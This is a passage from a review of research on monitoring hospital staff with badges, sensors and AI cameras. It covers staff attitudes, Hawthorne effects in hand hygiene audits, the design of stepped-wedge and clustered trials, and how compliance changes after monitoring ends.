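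van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers three times. They argue that people's decision to comply with a system, adjust their behaviour to it or resist it depends heavily on whether they think it judges them out of context. A nurse who gets a missed hand cleaning on her record for running to a cardiac arrest would have exactly that complaint.

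The 2020 Ravid analysis gives some support to two remedies. People saw monitoring as fairer when they had some control over it (0.26, from seven samples) and when the employer was more open about it (0.22, from eight). Both results concern perceptions, so they do not show that staff who find a system fair will follow the rules more closely.

### Weakened personal responsibility

Monitoring can increase rule-breaking. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 US employees. Those who were monitored were more likely to report breaking rules, for example by stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. Employers might simply have been monitoring people they already distrusted, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a set of tasks, told half of them that they were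 under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, because they see ensuring honesty as the employer's job once the employer does the checking. Employees who felt fairly treated had a smaller drop in their sense of responsibility.

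Siegel and colleagues found a weak average correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and deviance across 11 samples, although Thiel called the correlation strong in an interview with BRINK News. The average also relies on reports by employees or their co-workers, nearly all from outside the laboratory, so it can't show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first. The cheating experiment is better evidence of cause, but cheating on a researcher's task harms nobody, whereas a nurse who skips a safety check may harm a patient she knows.

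This is therefore the least certain of the predictions for hospitals. If it holds there, the damage should appear in places the system doesn't monitor. Staff might clean their hands at every monitored doorway but grow careless at an unmonitored one, assuming the system would alert them if something were wrong.

Advisory Board (2022), which advises healthcare organisations, passed on Thiel and colleagues' advice to treat employees fairly and present monitoring as a way to empower them. Some evidence supports treating employees fairly, but there is much less for presenting monitoring as empowering without changing who sees the data.

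### Whether people prefer software or a person

Schlund and Zitek's results suggest that people prefer a human watcher, but Raveendhran and Fast found the opposite. They offered 117 students a choice of two apps that would track them during a test, one run by an algorithm and one by an analyst, and 79% chose the algorithm. The choice was real, because the students expected to use the app later that week. In another experiment, 215 business students preferred a job offer from a company where an algorithm controlled the tracking badges. They expected to worry less there about what other people thought of them.

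In the smart badge experiment, people preferred the algorithm even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions (2.91 against 2.59), so the testing app's helpful purpose doesn't seem to fully explain the conflict. People's experience probably matters too. Raveendhran and Fast's participants mostly imagined a tracker that worked, while those in the theme park experiments had just received a rebuke, which many of them thought was wrong.

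People who prefer being tracked by an algorithm to being tracked by a person may still not welcome it. When Raveendhran and Fast described a workplace with no monitoring, 82% of participants liked the situation, compared with 47% when an algorithm did the tracking and about 41% when a person did.

In most hospitals, software produces the flags and a manager reads them. This combination has the drawbacks found in both sets of experiments, because staff may fear that the software will assess them wrongly and that a colleague will think less of them as a result. The two research teams agree that people mind monitoring least when the software gives its results to the person concerned for her own use. This arrangement may or may not change clinical behaviour.

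### What clinical staff say

Some nurses welcome AI monitoring. *Nurses' Perception of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Monitoring Systems* (Jalal, Jalal and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 246 randomly selected nurses at three hospitals in Al-Ahsa, Saudi Arabia, about AI that checks infection control. It classed 64.6% of them as positive, 24.4% as neutral and 11% as negative. The nurses' reasons were mostly practical. About 64% agreed that AI improved their compliance, a similar share saw it as support for nurses, and 62% said it gave clear feedback they could act on.

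These answers should not be taken at face value. All five attitude statements were favourable to AI, and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. Only a third of the nurses had received training on AI in infection control, and the paper describes no particular system, so it is unclear what many of them had in mind when they agreed that "the AI system" had improved their compliance. The researchers did not observe anyone's infection control. The paper also gives an average knowledge score of 17 out of 20, but the scores for the five topics add up to 13.6.

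Even in this favourable survey, 41.9% of respondents saw a risk of ethical problems such as surveillance and breaches of confidentiality. A nurse can want help with infection control and still worry about how else the hospital will use the record.

In a small Canadian study, staff reactions depended heavily on whom the system tracked. Haslam-Larmer, Grigorovich and colleagues (2024), in *Factors That Influence Successful Adoption of Real-Time Location Systems*, surveyed 20 staff on a dementia unit that had fitted its patients with location bracelets. All 20 thought it acceptable to track people with dementia. Four thought it acceptable to track staff, 12 thought it unacceptable, and four had no view either way.

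All of the staff felt confident about learning to use new devices, and 15 planned to use the patient system often or always. In interviews, staff said it cut the time they spent searching for patients and gave them peace of mind. The system never tracked the staff, so nobody knows whether their stated objection to being tracked would have led them to refuse a badge. But a hospital can't treat enthusiasm for a patient monitoring system as consent to use it on employees.

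Diaz describes a survey from September 2026 in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking at their workplace. The figure doesn't show how many of them object to the tracking or whether any work differently because of it. A manager or union should check who paid for the survey, whom it covered and what it counted as tracking before using the figure in a business case or a grievance.

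Wells and Park's November 2026 report comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and is best read as advocacy research. They draw on focus groups with nurses, a workshop and an inventory of AI tools to argue that hospitals are adopting AI hastily and in ways that harm nurses. Focus groups can reveal complaints that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how common those complaints are.

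The report's fictional nurse, Susan, deals with at least eight kinds of AI technology in a single shift, and Wells and Park say nurses often have to use untested tools without knowing who is responsible when one makes an error. Staff may therefore judge a new hand hygiene camera partly by their experience with the scheduling software. A hospital that has already lost their trust over one system should expect more difficulty introducing the next one.

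### How far the predictions carry over

Clinicians may react better or worse to monitoring than call-centre workers do. Most already want what a safety system is meant to achieve, so they may find its purpose easier to believe. But a record of lapses could threaten a nurse's professional registration as well as her job, which might make monitoring more stressful than it is in telephone sales. Siegel and colleagues say that monitoring may have other effects in work such as healthcare, where people depend on the employee.

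Ward work also relies on favours that no system records, such as answering a colleague's call bell. *Monitoring what and how* (2015) links unpredictable monitoring of individuals to less of this helping. The 2020 Ravid analysis also associates invasive monitoring in general with less helping, but its estimate (−0.19) is too imprecise to rule out no effect. A hospital that tracks individuals should at least watch for a decline in helping.

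Predictions about attitudes are the safest to carry over from other workplaces. People in many kinds of work prefer monitoring that is open, limited and partly under their own control, and the dementia unit's staff wanted similar limits on monitoring of themselves. Monitoring is also likely to add stress, though how much it would add on a ward is unknown. Predictions about behaviour are much weaker because behaviour depends on what the system measures and what staff can neglect unnoticed.

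Early enthusiasm is also a poor guide. Staff in the Jerusalem intensive care unit welcomed their bracelets at first, but the errors put them off. A survey taken before launch would miss this kind of change because staff have not yet seen the system make mistakes.

### Asking the hospital's own staff

A hospital can improve its forecast by running a small experiment before it buys anything. It could write two descriptions of the same badge system, identical except that the manager receives named results in one and only the wearer receives them in the other. Each staff member would read one description, chosen at random, and say how acceptable the system is and whether they would wear the badge. Any clear difference between the two groups' answers would come from who receives the results. The hospital would learn much more this way than by asking everyone a general question about "AI monitoring".

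Schlund and Zitek found a gap in autonomy of 0.3 standard deviations between evaluation by software and by a person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, the experiment would need about 175 people per description. A single ward can't supply that many, so a smaller hospital would learn more from interviews. The questions should include some that are unfavourable to the system, which the Al-Ahsa survey lacked, and should cover tracking staff separately from tracking patients.

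The answers should be anonymous, but even then they will only describe what staff intend to do. During a pilot, the hospital can compare them with what staff do by counting how many wear the badge after the first month, how many open their own results, and how many ask to move to a ward without the system.

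## Measuring behaviour when observation changes it

Recorded compliance often rises after a hospital starts monitoring. Staff may be cleaning their hands more often in general, or only while they think someone is watching. The hospital may also have changed how it counts compliance. To tell these explanations apart, the hospital has to know what staff do when nobody is watching, which is hard to find out.

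Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of hand hygiene that used dispensers and badges without AI. One study, in São Paulo, used software that interprets camera images.

### How much difference an auditor makes

In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used a location system to record every use of soap and hand rub on two organ transplant wards in Canada for eight months. The hospital's hand hygiene auditors wore tags, so the researchers could work out which dispensers were within an auditor's sight. Auditors might have gone to busy places at busy times, so the researchers made three comparisons.

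| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour | Alternative explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 | |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 | It was a busy time of day |
| The same dispensers in an earlier week | 1.07 | It was a busy part of the ward |
| The same dispensers 1 to 5 minutes before the auditor came | 1.50 | The auditor arrived when staff were already busy |

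Staff used hand hygiene dispensers roughly three times as often near an auditor, and the increase began after the auditor arrived. The increase occurred only in hallways, and Srigley and colleagues found no significant change inside patient rooms, which auditors rarely entered, according to *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (Medical Xpress, 2014).

In *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015) compared hand hygiene with and without an observer in the room. A student told the nurses in charge of four-bed rooms in an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany, that she was observing hand hygiene, then stayed for two hours at a time. Dispensers counted every use throughout the eight-hour shift. Across 48 audits, staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour while she was there and 8 times an hour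 during the rest of the shift.

A shift with two audited hours and six unaudited hours would therefore have:

(2 × 21) + (6 × 8) = 90 hand cleanings

If the hospital assumed that the audited hours were typical, it would estimate 8 × 21 = 168 dispenser uses per eight-hour shift, nearly twice the actual average of 87. The rate outside the audits was only 7.5 uses an hour, so a shift with no audit would have about 60.

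### How quickly the effect fades

In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues followed two transplant wards in Toronto from May 2018 to January 2019. Auditors stood openly on the wards for an hour at a time. In the room closest to the auditor, hand cleaning rose from 3.98 to 9.86 times an hour. The rise was smaller in rooms further away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

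*The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, a systematic review by Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), gives the hourly rates from this study. Staff cleaned their hands 4.08 times an hour before the audit, 5.72 times during it and 5.6 times shortly afterwards. An hour later the rate was back to 4.06.

The effect ended even sooner in the newest study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), which describes ten early-morning audits in a German intensive care unit. Hand cleaning increased as soon as each audit began and returned to its earlier level as soon as it ended. Staff clearly knew what to do, so Rahe and colleagues doubt that more training would help. Occasional audits are therefore a poor way to keep hands clean for the rest of the week, though they may be useful for correcting someone's technique on the spot.

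The observer recorded 70% compliance, which Rahe and colleagues reduce by 24% to estimate a true figure of about 53%. However, the rate they report for the same time on other days is a third lower than during audits (2.6 cleanings per patient per hour, compared with 3.9), which would put true compliance nearer 47%.

### Same system, with and without an observer

Medical Xpress (2018) reports that hand-hygiene compliance at an Australian teaching hospital fell from more than 90% to 30% when automated dispensers replaced human auditors. Staff probably cleaned their hands less without the auditors. But the measuring method also changed, as it did at the burn centre, so not all of the drop can be attributed to the Hawthorne effect.

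In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same electronic system with and without human observers present. They fitted two intensive care rooms in São Paulo with infrared cameras, and machine-learning software detected when staff touched the patient or equipment. While human observers were present, they recorded 64.7% compliance and the system recorded 70.6%. With no observer there, the system recorded 40.3% across 26,421 opportunities, about 30 percentage points below its earlier figure and 24 below the observers' figure.

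Some of that gap may have other causes. The system ran day and night, but the observers recorded 64% of their hand hygiene opportunities in the morning and only 5% at night. The observers were doctors in uniform who, if asked, said they were looking for problems that needed correcting. The researchers believe the staff never learned about the audits. If so, staff were reacting to a doctor watching the room, which is still a Hawthorne effect but a less specific one. Three of the researchers are inventors on a patent for this kind of system.

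### Who reacts most

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (2018) compared hand hygiene compliance when staff knew they were being observed (overt observation) and when they didn't (covert observation). At a teaching hospital in Taiwan, 38 overt observers, mostly nurses, and 93 covert observers, mostly medical students, recorded 31,522 opportunities for hand hygiene over 15 months. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by profession, department, place and time. Compliance was 78% under overt observation and 55% under covert observation.

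The gap was 30 points for nurses but 11 for physicians, and 41 points in outpatient clinics but 11 in intensive care. If nurses and physicians in fact cleaned their hands equally often, an open audit in this hospital would show nurses 19 points ahead. A manager who used the audit to decide which profession needed help could easily choose the wrong one.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because secrecy was not the only difference between the two groups of observers. The hospital paid the covert observers $0.30 for each opportunity they reported, which gave them a reason to watch at busy times, when compliance tends to be lower. If they did, the Hawthorne effect would look larger than it was.

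Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, found almost no gap at another hospital. Across nine intensive care units in Shiraz, Iran, compliance was 58.4% under overt observation and 60.3% under covert observation. They suggest that staff were so used to being observed that they no longer reacted, or that they had spotted the covert observers. The covert observers were nurses from the same units, so they may also have judged their colleagues generously.

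Measured compliance also depends on who is observing. In the German unit that Rahe and colleagues studied, a student recorded 70% compliance, while a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded between 80% and 85% over the years.

Purssell and colleagues found only nine studies that compared a routine open audit with another method at the same time. In the published version of their review, estimates of the effect range from −6.9% to 65.3%. A negative figure means compliance was lower during the open audit.

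A hospital therefore can't just divide its audited rate by three, as the Canadian and Jena results might suggest. Hagel and colleagues warn against this, citing a study in which an observer raised compliance from 79% to 98% on a ward with good habits but only from 40% to 47% on a ward with poor ones. By contrast, an expert task force lists low baseline compliance as a factor that makes the effect larger, in *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*. Until someone resolves this disagreement, each hospital has to measure the effect on its own wards.

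### Why events per hour are not compliance

Several of these studies counted how often staff cleaned their hands, but compliance also depends on how often they should have done so. Suppose staff clean their hands 20 times in a busy hour with 40 opportunities, and 8 times in a quiet hour with 16. The count falls by 60%, but compliance is 50% in both hours.

The choice of comparison period matters most when audits take place at a particular time of day. In Rahe and colleagues' unit, staff cleaned their hands four to five times per patient per hour between 7 and 9 a.m., compared with an average of 1.72 outside the audit period. An 8 a.m. audit compared with that average would appear to show a large Hawthorne effect even if nobody noticed the observer. The researchers therefore compared the audited rooms with the same rooms at the same hour on days without an audit. In neighbouring rooms, staff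 cleaned their hands 3.1 times per patient per hour during the audits. This was more than on days without an audit, so the observer may have had some effect next door, but the difference may also have been due to chance.

Hagel and colleagues estimated compliance from the number of times staff cleaned their hands. Their observer counted about 11 opportunities per patient per hour. Staff cleaned their hands about five times per patient per hour when she was present, which gives 45% compliance, and about twice when she was away, which gives less than 20%. The 45% is close to the 51% she recorded directly. The lower estimate assumes that there were just as many opportunities when she was away. If there were only seven per patient per hour, compliance would have been about 27%.

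In Jena, fewer than 5% of the hand cleanings the observer saw fell outside the World Health Organization's five moments for hand hygiene, so staff were not simply using the dispenser to impress her. The uncertainty is mostly about how many times staff should have cleaned their hands, which a dispenser can't count. Camera software or location badges can estimate this number, but their classification errors affect the result.

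### Whether automated monitoring removes the effect

Staff who know about the sensors in automated systems may react to them, as they may to human observers. Hagel and colleagues are therefore only partly right that automated systems avoid the Hawthorne effect. The task force notes that some studies have suggested the same as Hagel and colleagues.

Staff in Jena knew that the dispensers recorded hand hygiene, so the 8 events an hour reflect their behaviour with a sensor and no auditor. Nobody measured what they would have done without either. The study shows that an anonymous counter influenced staff much less than a person in the room did, but it can't show that the counter had no influence. A badge that reports each nurse by name to her manager might influence staff considerably more than the counter did.

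A constant observation effect would be good for patients. An auditor's presence distorts the figures because staff change their behaviour only while the auditor is there. A sensor stays in place, so if it leads staff to clean their hands all year, the improvement is real.

Pires, Gayet-Ageron and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Wearing a Novel Electronic Wearable Device on Hand Hygiene Compliance*, hoped to produce a "permanent sense of being observed". At a geriatric hospital in Geneva, 97 volunteers on 12 wards agreed to use a wristband and a bottle of hand rub fitted with a flow meter. For the first month, the device only recorded. After that, it also vibrated when the wearer had poured enough hand rub and again after 15 seconds of rubbing.

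Compliance was 66.6% before the device, 67.9% while it only recorded and 62.9% once it gave feedback. After adjustment for the date and other differences, the device had no detectable effect on compliance. However, human observers measured compliance in all three periods, so staff were already being watched during every measurement. Any effect of the device might have appeared only when the observers were away.

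An effect can also fade as staff get used to the equipment. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene*, in Becker's ASC Review, describes a Toronto rehabilitation unit that used an electronic system for three four-week periods, six months apart. Dispenser use rose when the system was in place, then fell with continued use of the system until the next period began. A four-week pilot could therefore measure mostly the effect of novelty.

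Staff may also mainly change the behaviour that the system measures. In Geneva, the typical amount of hand rub rose from 1.12 to 1.71 millilitres once the vibrations began, and the typical rubbing time rose from 6.5 to 8 seconds. The device measured and prompted both. It did not measure whether staff cleaned their hands at the right moments, and that did not improve. The vibrations probably did more than the sense of being recorded, but a hospital that looked only at the device's data would still have seen a clear success and missed that compliance had not improved.

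### Getting a baseline without deceiving staff

A trial needs to record how staff behave before they know about the system. If the hospital announces the sensors before it starts measuring, the baseline will include any reaction to the announcement, and the system will look less effective than it is. If an auditor measures the baseline and the sensors measure the result, the system may even look harmful.

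The simplest solution is to observe staff secretly, but Purssell and colleagues note that the World Health Organization does not recommend covert audits, because they may be unethical and staff who find out may feel mistrust and resentment. The damage could be worse with a new monitoring system, since the hospital would be asking staff to trust it with their data just after secretly collecting some.

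Secrecy is also hard to keep up. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an interview study, a member of an infection prevention team described a nurse warning colleagues when the auditors appeared: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Some hospitals used students as observers instead. Staff did not recognise them for the first month but then quickly worked out who they were.

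Many hospitals already know how much hand rub each ward orders, so they can get a baseline from past months without watching anyone. This measure is crude because it doesn't show when staff used the hand rub or how often they should have. It can still show whether a ward's use was already rising before the sensors arrived.

Another option is to tell staff that the hospital will collect anonymous ward totals at some point in the coming year, without giving the dates. Staff representatives and an ethics committee could agree in advance on what the hospital will count, who will see the data and when staff will learn the results. The hospital should not record names at this stage or discipline anyone on the basis of the baseline. This is still partly covert, but staff know about it in general terms and can object.

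A third approach is to install the sensors openly and wait for staff to get used to them. In Rahe and colleagues' study, the hospital allowed six months for staff to get used to the new dispensers before a first trial audit. Researchers can use a baseline collected after such a wait to measure the effect of later additions, such as named scores or a vibrating badge, but not the effect of the sensors themselves. Purssell and colleagues found no studies that tested how well habituation works, so hospitals have to guess how long to wait.

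### Staggering the start

Comparing one ward before and after the launch is not enough, even with a good baseline. An outbreak, a change of ward manager or the arrival of new junior doctors could change hand hygiene at the same time. If the hospital starts with its worst ward, that ward will also tend to improve by chance, because an exceptionally bad month is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

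A stepped-wedge trial deals with much of this. Every ward eventually gets the system, but in random order, so the wards still waiting serve as comparisons. *The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)*, which covered 60 wards in 16 hospitals in England and Wales, used this design partly for fairness and partly to avoid disappointing hospitals that would otherwise have missed out. The Geneva trial used it too, with three wards in each group. Its plan was roughly as follows.

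| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No device | Recording only | Feedback | Feedback | Feedback | Feedback |
| 2 | No device | No device | Recording only | Feedback | Feedback | Feedback |
| 3 | No device | No device | No device | Recording only | Feedback | Feedback |
| 4 | No device | No device | No device | No device | Recording only | Feedback |

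The month of recording only is worth copying. It separates the effect of wearing a sensor from the effect of being prompted by it.

The analysis has to compare wards at the same date. In Geneva, compliance drifted down during the study, and most of the feedback came in the later months. In a simple comparison, the odds of cleaning hands were 38% lower with feedback than at baseline, which suggested that the device did harm. Once Pires and colleagues allowed for the date and other differences, the odds ratio was 1.03, or almost no change (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.42). Starting from 66.6% compliance, that interval runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so the trial could not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

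By month 6, every ward in the table has feedback, so none are left for comparison. A hospital can fix this by keeping a few wards without the system until the trial ends, and these should resemble the others. In the Feedback Intervention Trial, the odds of staff cleaning their hands rose by 44% in intensive care but by 6% on general and elderly care wards, where the change may have been due to chance. Comparing monitored intensive care units with unmonitored general wards would confuse the effect of the system with differences between types of ward.

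Pires and colleagues excluded staff who work on several wards because they can carry new habits to the comparison wards. A hospital that can't do this should at least record how many staff work on more than one ward. It should also keep the number of audits and visits by the infection prevention team the same on every ward. Otherwise, a launch that brings managers onto the ward every day could produce an improvement unrelated to the sensors.

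### An outcome the system doesn't measure

A study's main result should be measured independently of the monitoring system being tested. The system has no data from before it was installed, and staff can learn to trigger a sensor without making patients safer. For example, a nurse who presses a hand sanitiser dispenser on her way through a door and wipes the liquid on her uniform is still recorded as compliant.

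Human observers can provide a separate measure if they limit their own effect on staff behaviour. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, a randomised trial, observers who did not work on the units stood in the hallway with a cover story. They left after 15 minutes because earlier work suggested that compliance starts to rise at about that point. A hospital that rejects cover stories can use short, open visits at random times. Measured compliance will be too high, but the results will be easier to compare if the same observers visit every ward on the same schedule and don't know which wards have switched the system on.

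Anonymous dispenser counts from before and after the launch can then show what happened when the observers were away. The hypothetical figures below give hand cleanings per patient per hour at similar times of day.

| With an observer | Without an observer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 before, 5.2 after | 2.0 before, 3.5 after | Staff clean their hands more when no observer is present |
| 5.0 before, 6.5 after | 2.0 before, 2.0 after | Staff react more strongly to observers, but their ordinary behaviour hasn't changed |
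| 5.0 before, 5.0 after | 2.0 before, 2.0 after | Any rise on the system's dashboard probably comes from how it counts |

The hospital should also track at least one safety task that the system doesn't monitor, such as cleaning shared equipment between patients, in case staff start to neglect it.

Infections are the outcome patients care about, and sensors can't influence how a laboratory counts them. *Group Electronic Monitoring of Hand Hygiene on Inpatient Units* (2020), a stepped-wedge study in five Ontario hospitals with 746 monitored beds, was designed to measure both infections and hand hygiene. But infections are rare, which makes a reduction hard to detect. A simple trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in infections from 5% to 4% of patients. A trial that assigns whole wards would need more, because patients and staff on the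 same ward tend to resemble each other.

### Why the number of wards matters most

Nurses on the same ward share a manager, a layout and a set of habits, so once a hospital has watched 100 hand cleaning opportunities there, the next 100 add little information about how staff on other wards would behave. Statisticians call this similarity within wards clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between wards. At an ICC of 0, observations from the same ward are no more alike than observations from different wards, and at an ICC of 1, all observations from the same ward are identical.

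The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the useful sample:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here, m is the number of observations on each ward. With 10 wards, 200 observations on each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The hospital's 2,000 observations therefore provide only as much information as about 183 independent ones (2,000 / 10.95).

| Plan | Total observations | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations |
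|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wards, 200 each | 2,000 | 10.95 | 183 |
| 10 wards, 400 each | 4,000 | 20.95 | 191 |
| 20 wards, 100 each | 2,000 | 5.95 | 336 |
| 20 wards, 200 each | 4,000 | 10.95 | 365 |

Doubling the observations on the same 10 wards adds almost no information, while spreading the original 2,000 over 20 wards nearly doubles it. With an ICC of 0.05, 10 wards can never provide more information than 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent observations, however long the sensors run. BioVigil's 67.7 million recorded opportunities came from 25 hospitals, so if the ICC for hospitals were also 0.05, they would provide no more information than 500 independent observations.

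Ignoring clustering can make a chance difference look like a success. Suppose five of the 10 wards have the system, five don't, and compliance is around 50%. If the hospital treats all 2,000 observations as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4 points, and a 10-point difference looks conclusive. Including the design effect raises the margin to between 14 and 15 points, so the same difference could easily be chance. Comparing each ward with its own baseline helps because it removes some of the lasting differences between wards.

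The cluster size, m, is easy to get wrong. Pires and colleagues planned their trial with an ICC of 0.015 and five staff per ward, for a design effect of only 1.06. With 200 observations per ward, the same ICC would give a design effect of about 4. Observations also cluster within people. The Geneva observers typically recorded 72 opportunities per participant, and a careful nurse will be careful at most of hers. The analysis allowed for clustering within both participants and wards.

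A hospital with four similar wards can't run a convincing trial alone, even if its sensors record every doorway for a year. It can join with other hospitals, as those in Ontario did, or treat its own results as a pilot and not use them to claim that the system works.

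## Choosing feedback that lasts, and what happens when monitoring stops

Few studies of staff monitoring cover enough wards, for long enough, to show whether an improvement lasts. The main exception is a US study, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which followed 71 units in 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years. It also tracked what happened in some units after the hospital stopped the monitoring. The units used radio badges without AI. Only smaller, shorter studies have examined software that interprets images.

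### Three and a half years of badges

The data came from Proventix, the company that supplied the badges, and covered more than 5,200 caregivers. The badges tracked room entries and dispenser use, much like those in Syracuse. Managers received hand hygiene rates for each person and for the unit, and could share the results with staff or raise them with individuals. By August 2013, the system had recorded more than 20 million hand hygiene opportunities.

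The units started at different times over three years, so the units still waiting served as a comparison, much as in a stepped-wedge trial. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* also reports that hand cleaning did not change among staff without badges. But each hospital chose its own start date. If a hospital bought badges in the same month it appointed an energetic infection prevention lead, the results would combine the effects of both.

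Hand cleaning rose sharply when monitoring began, kept rising until month 20, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and then gradually declined. After three years, staff were using the dispensers about as often as in the first month of monitoring, still far more than before the badges. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to erase the whole gain, but this projection goes well beyond their data. Even the third-year figures come only from the earliest customers, because only units that started by August 2010 could have had three years of monitoring when the study ended.

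The average also includes sites that did not improve. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports that compliance rose at 55 of the 71 sites, which leaves more than a fifth where it did not.

Units where staff already cleaned their hands relatively often gained more than the others. In an earlier conference abstract, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) describe these as units with stronger social norms for hand hygiene. Chance alone would usually move the best units back towards the average, so the difference is probably real, though it could reflect better managers rather than stronger norms. A hospital that introduces badges to improve its worst wards may find that they help least there.

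### What happened after the badges went

After individual monitoring ended in nine units, hand cleaning fell below its level before the badges were introduced. RFID Journal reports that 12 units at nine hospitals stopped monitoring, typically after a year, when the money ran out. It also reports that only some of the hospitals kept counting dispenser use, which may explain why the abstract lists only nine units.

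The size of the fall is unclear, because two summaries of the study give different figures.

| Units and measure | Before monitoring | During monitoring | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, compliance (RFID Journal) | About 40% | About 55% | Not applicable |
| Units that stopped, compliance (RFID Journal) | About 46% | Not given separately | About 44% |
| All units, dispenser uses per bed per day (UCLA Anderson Review) | 28.4 | 46 at launch | Not applicable |
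| Units that stopped, dispenser uses per bed per day (UCLA Anderson Review) | 35 | Not given separately | 28.4 |

Hand cleaning fell to about 4% below its original level by the first measure and 19% below by the second. UCLA Anderson Review gives the same number, 28.4, for all units before monitoring and for the units that stopped afterwards, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Without badges, the system could not tell when staff entered a room, so the compliance rates before and after monitoring are presumably estimates from dispenser use. The direction of the change is more reliable than either figure for its size.

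### Why hand cleaning fell so far

Staats and colleagues suggest that outside pressure had "crowded out" the staff's own motivation. In their explanation, a nurse who used to clean her hands to protect her patients increasingly did it, once she wore a badge, because the system might record a miss. When the badge was taken away, that reason disappeared and her original one did not return. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, says in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the team had thought a fall in hand-washing possible but was still somewhat surprised, and that they have no data on the psychology behind it.

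The idea is plausible and resembles Thiel and colleagues' argument that monitored people leave responsibility for their conduct to the employer, but other explanations fit the same numbers.

Staff may have concluded from the removal that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene, a possibility that RFID Journal also raises. If so, managers could prevent the fall by continuing to talk about hand hygiene. But if staff have lost their own motivation, they will clean their hands less even when managers stay interested. The researchers had no information on what managers did, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

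The units that stopped monitoring were also not a random sample. They began with above-average compliance, and most belonged to hospitals that had run out of money for the system. The fall in compliance is measured against the same units' own past, so a lasting difference between hospitals can't explain it, but a budget crisis could if the units also lost nurses.

Empty beds could have the same effect, since the researchers divided dispenser uses by the number of beds. Suppose patients filled 90% of the beds before monitoring and 73% after it ended. Uses per bed would drop from 35 to 28.4 without any change in staff habits, unless the analysis adjusted for occupancy. With only nine units, one or two extreme cases can also change the average substantially.

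At least one result points the other way. Ecolab (2020), which sells a competing badge system, describes a trial on a 32-bed unit. Staff used the dispensers 918 times a day before they had badges, 2,001 times a day with them and 1,340 times a day after handing them back, still 46% more than at the start. This is a single unit in a seller's brochure, and the whole trial lasted about three months, so the habit might have survived for a few weeks and then faded. The Proventix customers had typically used their badges for a year before stopping, so their staff had also had longer to come to depend on them.

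The evidence suggests that wearing badges for a year does not reliably give staff a habit that lasts after they stop wearing them. Nobody has shown that monitoring destroys motivation.

### Feedback to a whole unit

A hospital can also give feedback without naming anyone. *Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures* (2012) describes a 17-bed intensive care unit that had cameras on every sink and dispenser from 2008. Door sensors detected each entry and exit, and auditors at an outside company watched the video and marked a pass or a fail. This arrangement, called remote video auditing, is similar to an AI camera system, except that people interpret the video.

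For the first 16 weeks the cameras ran without feedback to staff, and the pass rate was 6.5%. The hospital then put electronic boards in the hallways. Over the next 16 weeks the rate was 81.6%, and over the 75 weeks after that it was 87.9%.

*High-tech handwashing* (Today's Hospitalist, 2012) reports that the boards updated every ten minutes and showed rates by room, shift and type of staff. It also says supervisors had been receiving the results during the first 16 weeks. If so, sending results to supervisors achieved very little until the people on shift could see them too. Bruce Farber, an infectious disease specialist who worked on the study, thinks the boards made the difference because "e-mails tend to get forgotten".

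But the boards can't account for the whole jump from 6.5% to 81.6%. The hospital's observers had been recording about 60% under looser rules. The video auditors gave a pass only if staff cleaned their hands within ten seconds of entering or leaving, and some staff believed that wearing gloves was enough. In Relias Media's *Cameras + feedback = 88% HH compliance*, Farber says staff knew about the cameras but did not clearly understand their purpose. The hospital also reinforced training around the time it introduced the feedback. Some of the rise probably came from staff learning what the auditors counted, but there was no comparison unit to show how much.

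Armellino, Trivedi and colleagues repeated the programme in surgical intensive care (*Replicating changes in hand hygiene in a surgical intensive care unit*, 2013). That unit had much better hand hygiene from the start, which Farber attributes to a halo effect from the first unit. If he is right, its staff had begun to respond before the programme reached them, so the repeat was not a wholly independent test.

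Random assignment avoids many of these problems. In *Remote video auditing with real-time feedback*, Overdyk and Dowling (2015) studied the surgical safety checklist by randomly assigning rooms in a 23-room operating suite to receive real-time feedback or not.

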